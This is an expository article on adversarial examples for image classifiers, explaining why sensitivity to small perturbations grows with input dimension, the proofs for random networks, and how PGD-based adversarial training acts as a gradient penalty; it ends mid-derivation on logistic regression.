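# Adversarial training and image size: why sensitivity to small perturbations still grows with input dimension

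## Small perturbations, attack budgets and image size

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "traffic light". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal settings (weights) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a different label, while a person sees no difference. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such pictures by adjusting the image to increase the network's error, and noticed that other networks with a different design or different training pictures also misclassified many of them.

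Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and changed every colour value by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an altered picture as adversarial only if the network's label changes and a human annotator's label does not.

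Larger images usually make these attacks easier. Adversarial training makes them harder by training a network on the worst altered version of each picture that an attack can find, but in several experiments the network's sensitivity still rises with image size. Explaining why requires some mathematics of small changes and a rule for deciding when changes to a small image and a large one are equally small. Image size here means the input dimension d, the number of values in the input, which is height times width times the number of colour channels. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has d = 3,072, and one of 256×256 pixels has d = 196,608.

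### How a small change raises the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose that change, the attacker uses the loss gradient, a vector of d derivatives that give the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises.

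Take a grey image of three pixels whose loss gradient is g = (2, −1, 2). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. There are several ways to measure the size of a vector like this one:

- the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute entries: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry: 2

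The same norms measure the size of the perturbation δ that the attacker adds to the image. The attack budget ε is the largest size allowed, in a stated norm.

For a small perturbation δ, the loss at the new image is approximately the old loss plus g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that pixel. The attacker therefore maximizes g·δ within the budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets every pixel move by 0.01, so the best perturbation is δ = (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which matches the signs of the gradient. The loss rises by 0.05, which is 0.01 times the ℓ1 norm of g. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the loss rises by 0.03, or 0.01 times the ℓ2 norm. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.01, the attacker does best by changing only one of the steepest pixels, and the loss rises by 0.02, or 0.01 times the ℓ∞ norm.

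To first order, the best ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where g is the loss gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*). The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so ‖g‖_q is the largest value that g·δ can take when the perturbation δ has ℓp norm 1. The most important pair for images is ℓ∞ for the attack and ℓ1 for the gradient.

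Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less because its effects cancel. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the three pixels moves up or down by 0.01. The average change in the loss is zero and the typical (root-mean-square) change is 0.03, against 0.05 for the attack. This gap is modest with three pixels but widens with d. If all entries of the gradient have about the same magnitude m, the attack raises the loss by εmd, while the coin tosses typically change it by εm√d. The attack's effect is therefore about √d times as large, or 388 times for a 224×224 colour image.

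In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a similar result about labels. It extends a result for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Where the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be on the order of √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. In their example from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, that factor is about 400. Even if the perturbation must lie in a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest one that works is only about ten times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. Measurements on four image networks were within about 10% of that prediction on average.

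All of this assumes that the loss is linear within the attack budget, which is only roughly true. These networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces along a line through the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more pieces in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, and treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. It refutes the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece, but many short pieces can still add up to a fairly steady slope. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm predicted how easily a network could be fooled, almost regardless of how they had trained it. On enlarged versions of these photographs, they found that gradients were about twice as large around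 the test images as at the images themselves. So the first-order formula seems to predict the trend correctly but underestimate the damage.

### Comparing images of different sizes

Suppose an attack changes every input value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.01 at any image size. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.01√d and its ℓ1 norm is 0.01d, and both grow with the image although each pixel changes exactly as much as before. To hold the change per pixel fixed, the budget has to grow in step:

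εₚ = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

Here ε∞ is constant, so an ℓ2 budget grows as √d and an ℓ∞ budget stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this rule and also justify it by the signal-to-noise ratio, the ℓ2 length of the image divided by that of the perturbation. Natural photographs have about the same average squared pixel value at every resolution, so the length of the image grows as √d, and the ratio stays constant only if the length of the perturbation grows at the same rate. They intend the rule only as an order-of-magnitude approximation of human perception, since the eye also responds differently to fine and coarse patterns.

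A constant ℓ2 budget is much stricter for a large image than for a small one. The table starts from an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set as the standard for CIFAR-10 in its public ranking of defended networks. One grey level is 1/255 of the brightness range.

| Image (colour) | d | Typical change per value if the ℓ2 budget stays at 0.5 | ℓ2 budget that keeps the change at 2.3 grey levels |
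|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2.3 grey levels | 0.5 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.15 grey levels | 1 |
| 128×128 | 49,152 | 0.58 grey levels | 2 |
| 256×256 | 196,608 | 0.29 grey levels | 4 |

Two networks, one for 32×32 images and one for 256×256 images, might both have loss gradients of ℓ2 norm 1. Under the constant budget, the first-order formula gives a loss increase of 0.5 for each, so image size appears not to matter. Under the scaled budget, the increase is 0.5 for the smaller images and 4 for the larger ones. Equal gradient norms are plausible, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the ℓ2 norm of the output gradients does not depend on d in a broad class of untrained networks.

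A constant ℓ2 budget can even make larger images look safer. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging the 28×28-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST by copying each pixel into a square block. Doubling the width and height this way doubles the ℓ2 length of any perturbation enlarged along with the digit. Measured by ℓ2 length alone, the larger digits would seem twice as hard to attack, although each pixel changes by the same amount and the image contains no new information.

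Croce and colleagues apply an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to every ImageNet network, whatever its input size, because an ℓ∞ limit acts on each input value separately. Their ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is twice as large, at 8/255, so comparing scores between the two rankings mixes the effect of image size with the effects of different budgets, pictures and classes.

### Four measurements that can disagree

Experiments on image size report sensitivity in four ways, and the choice can change the answer.

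The measure of sensitivity that takes the least computation is the gradient norm averaged over many images, which requires no attack. Its known defect is that it depends on the scale of the network's output scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but it does change the loss and its gradient. A decision's robustness depends on the winning class's lead over its rivals, divided by the rate at which a perturbation can erode that lead. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote a bound of this form from Hein and Andriushchenko. If the correct class leads by 2 points and the difference between its score gradient and each rival's has an ℓ1 norm of at most 100 near the image, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.02, about five grey levels, can change the label. Multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the bound at 0.02. A rising gradient norm is therefore good evidence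 of rising sensitivity only if the leads have not risen with it.

Adversarial vulnerability is the share of images whose predicted class an attacker can change within a fixed budget. It measures changed decisions directly, but it depends heavily on the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared defences on CIFAR-10 by a closely related measure, the error rate under attack. Adversarial training had the lowest error of four defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). Another defence's error rose from 43% to 73% over the same range. An undefended network in the same test had an error of 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, and error rates so close to 100% would hide any effect of image size.

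Minimal distortion is the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on an image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) express it as mean squared error per pixel (the squared ℓ2 norm divided by d), which already corrects for image size. They summarise each network by the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of the images. Because the error is squared, a sixfold fall in this number means that the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of about 2.4.

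Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It also reflects the network's ordinary mistakes, so it can rank networks differently from the other measures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write it as accuracy on clean images times one minus the attack's success rate. Suppose a network for small images has 70% clean accuracy and the attack succeeds on 10% of the images the network gets right. Its robust accuracy is 63%. A network for large images with 90% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 72%. The second network is easier to attack but has the higher robust accuracy. Something similar can happen in their experiments at very small distortions, where networks for larger images may keep the higher accuracy even though it takes less distortion to fool them.

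Plotting robust accuracy against the budget is useful because the curve also shows how minimal distortions are distributed across the images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Adversarial Frontiers* comparing whole curves, because the curves of different networks cross. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking.

The three measures that rely on attacks can also underestimate vulnerability. Checking every permitted perturbation is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and record what it finds. As Croce and colleagues point out, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. If an attack searches large images less thoroughly than small ones, researchers will underestimate how much vulnerability grows with d.

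### The growth with d, and the question for adversarial training

The idea that sensitivity should grow with image size goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves each of d values by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the total by εmd. The shift therefore grows in proportion to d, even though the change per pixel stays the same. They argued that neural networks have the same problem because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. To support this, they showed that a single step along the signs of the loss gradient, now called the fast gradient sign method, could fool many kinds of model. With ε = 0.1, it raised the error of one CIFAR-10 network to 87%.

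Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate in the linear argument, which keeps m fixed as d grows. In standard practice, the initial weights of a neuron with d inputs have a typical size of 1/√d. Substituting this for m changes εmd to ε√d. From 32×32 to 256×256 pixels, d grows 64-fold but √d grows only eightfold.

Adversarial training lowers sensitivity. In an early test on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel left the error at 86.2% or more, as expected if the effects of the noise on different pixels mostly cancel out.

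Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested whether the growth with d persists after such training. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to the allowed region after each step. On artificially enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradient norms and vulnerability still grew with √d after moderate adversarial training. Stronger training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested real photographs at several resolutions and found that adversarially trained networks, too, could be fooled with less distortion per pixel as the images got larger.

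Sensitivity does not have to grow with image size under an ℓ∞ budget. A network could first average neighbouring pixels until the image is small, then classify the small image. Averaging cannot increase the largest change to any pixel, so this network would be no more vulnerable at a given ℓ∞ budget than the small-image classifier alone. Adversarial training rewards resistance to attack, and this solution is available at every image size, so the rise in sensitivity with d still needs an explanation.

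## Proofs about untrained networks: sensitivity grows with the square root of dimension

Networks start with random weights, and the usual rule for choosing the size of those weights makes sensitivity grow with √d before any training. A network could avoid this growth by averaging pixels first, but untrained networks don't do that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for the loss gradients of a broad class of untrained networks. Other researchers later proved that tiny perturbations also change the decisions of random networks.

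### One neuron

Consider a single neuron that multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the pixel values are scaled so that their average square is 1, and the weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance v, the variance of the output is v times the sum of the squared pixel values, or vd. To keep the output at the same scale for every image size, v has to be 1/d. Designers want a constant scale because a signal that grew or shrank at every layer of a deep network would soon be useless for training.

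The gradient of this output with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is √(2/π) times 1/√d, or about 0.8/√d. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is the sum of d such absolute values, or about 0.8√d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε therefore shifts the output by about 0.8ε√d, while the output itself is typically around 1.

| Image | d | Typical weight (1/√d) | ℓ1 norm of the gradient | Shift in output at ε = 0.01 | Chance that the shift can flip the sign |
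|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×32×32 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 44 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 3×224×224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 310 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

In the data of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 standard deviations is only about half a grey level. If the sign of the output decides the class, the attacker can change the class whenever the shift is larger than the output's absolute value. The output is normally distributed with variance 1, which gives the probabilities in the table.

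An ℓ2 attack with the same change per pixel shifts the output by 0.55 at the smaller image size and 3.9 at the larger one. The shift grows because the attack's ℓ2 budget grows with √d, while the ℓ2 norm of the weights stays at about 1.

For the shift to stop growing, the average absolute weight would have to shrink like 1/d instead of 1/√d. Drawing smaller random weights does not help. Weights of typical size 1/d keep the shift constant, but the output falls to about 1/√d, so the ratio of shift to output is the same as before. Weights this small can keep the output from shrinking only if they are coordinated with the image. A plain average is one example, because every weight is 1/d and the average brightness of a photograph does not fall as its resolution rises.

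### The theorems for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the one-neuron argument to networks with many layers of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the cross-entropy loss depends on the image only through these logits.

Since a ReLU blocks about half of the signals it receives, the weights need twice the variance to keep the signal at a constant scale. He initialisation, which Kaiming He and colleagues proposed in 2015, therefore gives each weight mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron (its in-degree). The theorems rest on five assumptions:

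- H1: a ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- H2: the neurons form layers, and a path through the network crosses each layer at most once.
- H3: every weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the in-degree.
- H4: weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: two different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

He initialisation satisfies H3 to H5 by design. H1 holds only approximately, because whether a neuron is active depends on the weights, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider it a very good approximation at initialisation.

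Their Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. Each entry of a logit's gradient has typical size 1/√d, and the ℓq norm of the loss gradient grows as d^(1/q − 1/2). Multiplying by the budget that keeps the change per pixel fixed gives

εₚ‖g‖_q ∝ d^(1/p) · d^(1/q − 1/2) = √d

because 1/p + 1/q = 1. The choice of norm cancels out, so the first-order damage grows as √d for every ℓp attack.

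Theorem 5 extends this to any feedforward network with linear connections and ReLUs that meets the five assumptions. The ℓ2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, which is enough for √d growth under ℓ2 attacks. For the other norms, the gradient must also be spread evenly over the pixels. The theorem guarantees this with a symmetry condition, which requires the paths from every pixel to the output to pass through the same collection of in-degrees. Fully connected networks meet the condition. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, deviate from it only at the edges, where fewer filter positions cover each pixel. Corollary 6 applies the result to any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, including strided convolutions, which shrink the image by skipping positions.

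The proof counts paths from a pixel to a logit:

1. By the chain rule, the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel is a sum over all paths between them. An active path contributes the product of its weights, and a path that a ReLU blocks contributes zero.
2. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights produces a term for every pair of paths. Two different paths from the same pixel must part somewhere, and the weights they take where they part are uncorrelated with mean zero. The average for the pair is therefore zero, and only the squares of single paths remain.
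3. Each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 2/n from the variance of the weight and a factor of 1/2 from the chance that the ReLU is open. Together they make 1/n.
4. Now imagine a walker who starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing one of each neuron's n inputs at random. The walker follows any given path with a probability equal to the product of the factors 1/n along it, exactly the path's contribution from the previous step. The walk always ends at some pixel, so the contributions of all paths from all pixels add up to 1.
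5. This sum is the average squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, which is therefore 1 whatever the image size. Under the symmetry condition each of the d pixels receives an equal share, 1/d, and the typical gradient entry is 1/√d.
6. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with weights that depend only on the predicted probabilities. Because the logit gradients are uncorrelated, its entries also scale as 1/√d.

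A network with one hidden layer shows why the architecture doesn't affect the result. Suppose 3,072 pixels feed 500 hidden neurons, which feed one logit. Each pixel has 500 paths to the logit, and each path contributes 1/500 × 1/3,072, so the total is 1/3,072. With 5,000 hidden neurons, each pixel would have ten times as many paths, but each would contribute a tenth as much because He initialisation shrinks the weights to compensate. The same cancellation happens at every layer except the input, so the total depends only on the number of pixels.

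These theorems do not cover residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, because a skip connection's fixed weight of 1 violates H3. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principles to carry over to residual networks but did not prove it.

The theorems also concern the loss gradient, which changes with the scale of the logits even if the network's classifications stay the same. Halving every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms divides all the logits by 1,024 and makes the gradients far smaller, but changing an image's classification still takes a perturbation of the same size.

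### Average pooling as an exception

Many convolutional networks shrink the image with average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values by their mean. A pooling neuron with *a* inputs gives each a fixed weight of 1/*a*, whereas a random weight would typically be about 1/√*a*. The path count uses squared weights, so each pooling weight contributes 1/*a*² where a convolution weight would contribute 1/*a*. Every pooling layer therefore divides the average squared gradient by *a*.

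Theorem 11 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describes the effect of average pooling when the pools don't overlap. With n pooling layers that average over a₁, …, aₙ values, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient scales as 1/√(a₁⋯aₙ), and the gradient's entries scale as 1/√(d·a₁⋯aₙ). If a network shrinks the image only by pooling, until one value per channel is left, the product a₁⋯aₙ grows in proportion to d. The gradient's entries then shrink as 1/d, and its ℓ1 norm stops growing. The theorem shows only that this norm would not depend on image size, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe such a network as completely robust.

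Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks of six convolutional layers, shrinking the image after every second layer by average pooling, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in a block) or strides. They trained 20 networks of each kind. All three kinds were about equally accurate, and those with average pooling were the hardest to fool, but the benefit was smaller than predicted. Three layers that each average four values should cut gradients by a factor of √64, or eight. After training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times as large as at initialisation, which did not happen with strides, so in this experiment training undid much of the protection that the architecture offered at the start. They suggest that training breaks their assumptions more severely when a network uses average pooling, but they could not say why.

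### From large gradients to changed decisions

Theorem 5 gives the slope at the image itself. For a perturbation to change the decision, that slope also has to continue far enough for the output to cross the boundary between classes. A separate series of proofs deals with this, mostly for networks with a single output whose sign gives the class.

These proofs measure distance in the ℓ2 norm. If the average squared pixel value is 1, the image has length √d, while the network's output and the ℓ2 norm of its gradient are both typically around 1. If the network were exactly linear, a step of length about 1 along the gradient would flip the output's sign. That step is about 1/√d of the image's length and changes each pixel by about 0.018 on a 3×32×32 image and 0.0026 on a 3×224×224 image. The hard part is showing that the gradient barely changes along the step.

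Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* that small perturbations can change the classification in most random networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network's output is at most about √(ln d), and the gradient norm stays above a constant within a distance of that order because few neurons switch on or off. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore reaches the decision boundary within that distance. The result holds for any distribution of images, even if some other classifier could solve the task robustly, so the weakness comes from the random network and not from the data. It also does not depend on the variance of the weights, which avoids the scale problem that affects statements about the loss.

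Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to fool a two-layer network with random weights. For smooth activation functions, the second derivatives of the output are only of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, so the network is almost linear over any distance much shorter than √d. The attacker needs to move the input a distance of only about 1. For ReLU networks, one fixed direction, a signed sum of the first-layer weight vectors, works across images, so the attacker doesn't need to compute the gradient at each image.

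Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, although the constants in their bounds grow quickly with depth. They also found that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can be nearly constant and have no adversarial examples. The path count gives such a network the same average squared gradient as a shallower one, so a large average gradient is not enough to prove that a network is easy to fool. The claim that first-order growth makes random networks vulnerable is therefore safest for networks of moderate depth.

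All of these proofs limited layer width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out. They showed that the network only has to be nearly linear along the one direction in which the attacker moves. That direction depends on the random weights, which complicates the analysis, so they fixed the few combinations of weights that determine it and treated the rest as freshly drawn. This let them prove that the attack works with a step only slightly longer than a constant, at any width that grows with d.

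Proofs for convolutional networks took longer because these networks reuse the same few weights across the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a geometric argument, which applies the same rotation to the vector of channel values at every position. A random first layer is as likely to have one set of weights as the rotated set, so the network's output has the same distribution for every rotated version of the image. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), at least half of the rotated versions do not give an output with the same sign as the original's. In high dimensions, any set that fills half of the space of rotated images lies close to almost every point in that space, so the original image almost certainly has a near neighbour whose output has a different sign. The argument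 does not provide a method for finding that neighbour.

It also needs many channels. When an image has more positions than channels, the guaranteed relative distance is at best about one over the number of channels, which is not small for a colour photograph at any resolution. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the distance to the expected 1/√d and showed that one gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 0.95. They split the convolution into frequencies, each of which acts on a small space, and showed that none amplifies its input by more than a constant factor. But their proof also requires the number of channels, including input channels, to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. Ordinary photographs have three channels at every resolution, so for them the √d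 result still depends on the average gradients in Corollary 6.

| Proof | Random networks covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth activation | width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat larger than d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth, no extreme differences in width |
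| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, nearly any activation | width grows with d, at any rate |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU or odd activation | many input channels; fixed depth for ReLU |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation | fixed depth, many channels, no large increase in channels between layers |

### A limit in the other direction, and residual networks

The proofs so far show that an attacker needs to move no further than about 1/√d of the image's length. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that the attacker usually can't do much better. For every ℓp norm, the nearest class boundary is, with high probability, at a relative distance of at least about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses the limit of infinitely wide layers, in which a random network's outputs for different images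 follow a joint normal distribution (a Gaussian process), and standard tools bound how much such a function can change within a small region. Sensitivity in these networks therefore grows about as fast as √d. By contrast, a perturbation in a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights can reach a constant fraction of the image's length before it crosses a boundary.

The guarantee describes a rate of growth, but its numerical value has little practical use. For d = 150,528 and a network without pooling, the constants and logarithms in the denominator of the ℓ1 bound come to about 386, which almost exactly cancels the √d of 388 in the numerator. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp.

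De Palma and colleagues' theorem allows skip connections, so it covers residual networks, but it only limits how fast sensitivity can grow and does not prove that it grows. The evidence for growth is experimental. At each image size, they attacked 200 random residual networks on ten random images each. From about 100 input values upwards, the median ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example fell in proportion to 1/√d, and the ℓ2 distance stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts.

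Pooling weakens De Palma and colleagues' guarantee, but this doesn't contradict Theorem 11, because the networks are different. De Palma and colleagues pool before the ReLU, where positive and negative values partly cancel, so pooling can shrink the output along with its gradient without making an attack harder. A weaker guarantee also doesn't prove that a network is more vulnerable. The comparison does show that the smaller gradients in Theorem 11 help only if the differences between the logits shrink less than the gradients do.

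None of these theorems covers transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in image classification. A transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from them using attention weights computed from the image. These weights change when an attacker changes the image, so neither the path count, which assumes fixed random weights, nor the proofs of near-linearity apply directly.

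The other large gap is that these proofs don't cover trained weights. Training makes the weights depend on the images and on one another, while every proof here assumes independence. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends the near-linearity argument to networks whose weights stay close to their initial values throughout training. For other trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat their theorems as order-of-magnitude predictions to be checked by experiment. De Palma and colleagues found that ordinary training hardly changed the distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST test images but cut it to about a third on CIFAR-10.

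## What adversarial training does to the gradients of the loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and E for the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the trainer could bring the expression close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

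### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they allowed each colour value to change by 8 grey levels and used seven attack steps of 2 levels each. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every colour value.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the altered image, and move every value by 2 levels in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
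3. Return any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been seven moves.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered image, and change the weights to lower the loss there.

A colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient entry stays positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

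The number of attack steps matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Under the one-step fast gradient sign attack | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

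Training on the one-step attack produced a network that resisted that attack and no stronger one.

### Why the weights follow the gradient at the attacked image

The last part of the training step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies this simplification. A small change to the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, by changing the loss at the old perturbation, and indirectly, by moving the worst perturbation. The indirect effect is negligible for a small enough change because the old perturbation was already at a maximum, so moving it could not increase the loss to first order. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary weight gradient at the worst perturbation.

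The theorem gives this result only if the loss is smooth in the weights, the attack finds the true maximum, and that maximum is unique. Mądry and colleagues thought uniqueness was unnecessary and stated a corollary that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample.

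Suppose two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss in a network with two weights. The weight gradient is (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. A trainer who finds only A moves the weights by −η(2, 1), where η is a small step size. The loss at A falls by 5η, but the loss at B rises by η, so the worst-case loss rises too, however small η is. Moving by −η(0, 1) would lower both losses. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues show that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and infer that the opposite step lowers it, but at a tie both steps can raise it.

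Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a direction that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They had no theoretical explanation for this. Ties may therefore matter little in practice.

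An attack that misses the maximum causes a more serious problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem then no longer strictly applies, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that a poor solution to the inner maximization can give a useless direction for updating the weights, or no direction at all. Training can also lower the loss at the images the attack finds while the worst-case loss stays high.

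Mądry and colleagues tested the reliability of PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Any search that relies on gradients is therefore unlikely to find a perturbation with a much higher loss, although an isolated one could still exist.

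### Training on attacked images as a gradient penalty

For small budgets, the min-max problem reduces to something simpler. By the first-order formula for the best ℓp attack on an image with loss gradient g, the inner maximum is

max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

and minimising it means minimising the clean loss plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss. Half of the objective then contains no perturbation, and the penalty is half as large:

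½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_q

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this second formula as their Proposition 3. For the three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 2) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, training on attacked images alone adds 0.05 to the loss, and training on the average adds 0.025.

Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the norm that grows with √d in untrained networks. With ℓ2 attacks it penalizes the ℓ2 norm, and the objective becomes double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The name refers to the two steps needed to apply such a penalty directly, which are computing the input gradient and then differentiating its norm with respect to the weights. This takes second derivatives. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives, because it differentiates the loss itself on an image the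 attack has already changed.

### An exact case: logistic regression

In logistic regression the inner maximum has a formula that holds at any budget. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and predicts one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, by the sign of the score. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive for a correct prediction. Since the loss only ever falls as the margin rises, the attacker should make the margin as small as possible. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation moves every pixel by ε against the sign of yw, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The adversarial loss is therefore

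log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

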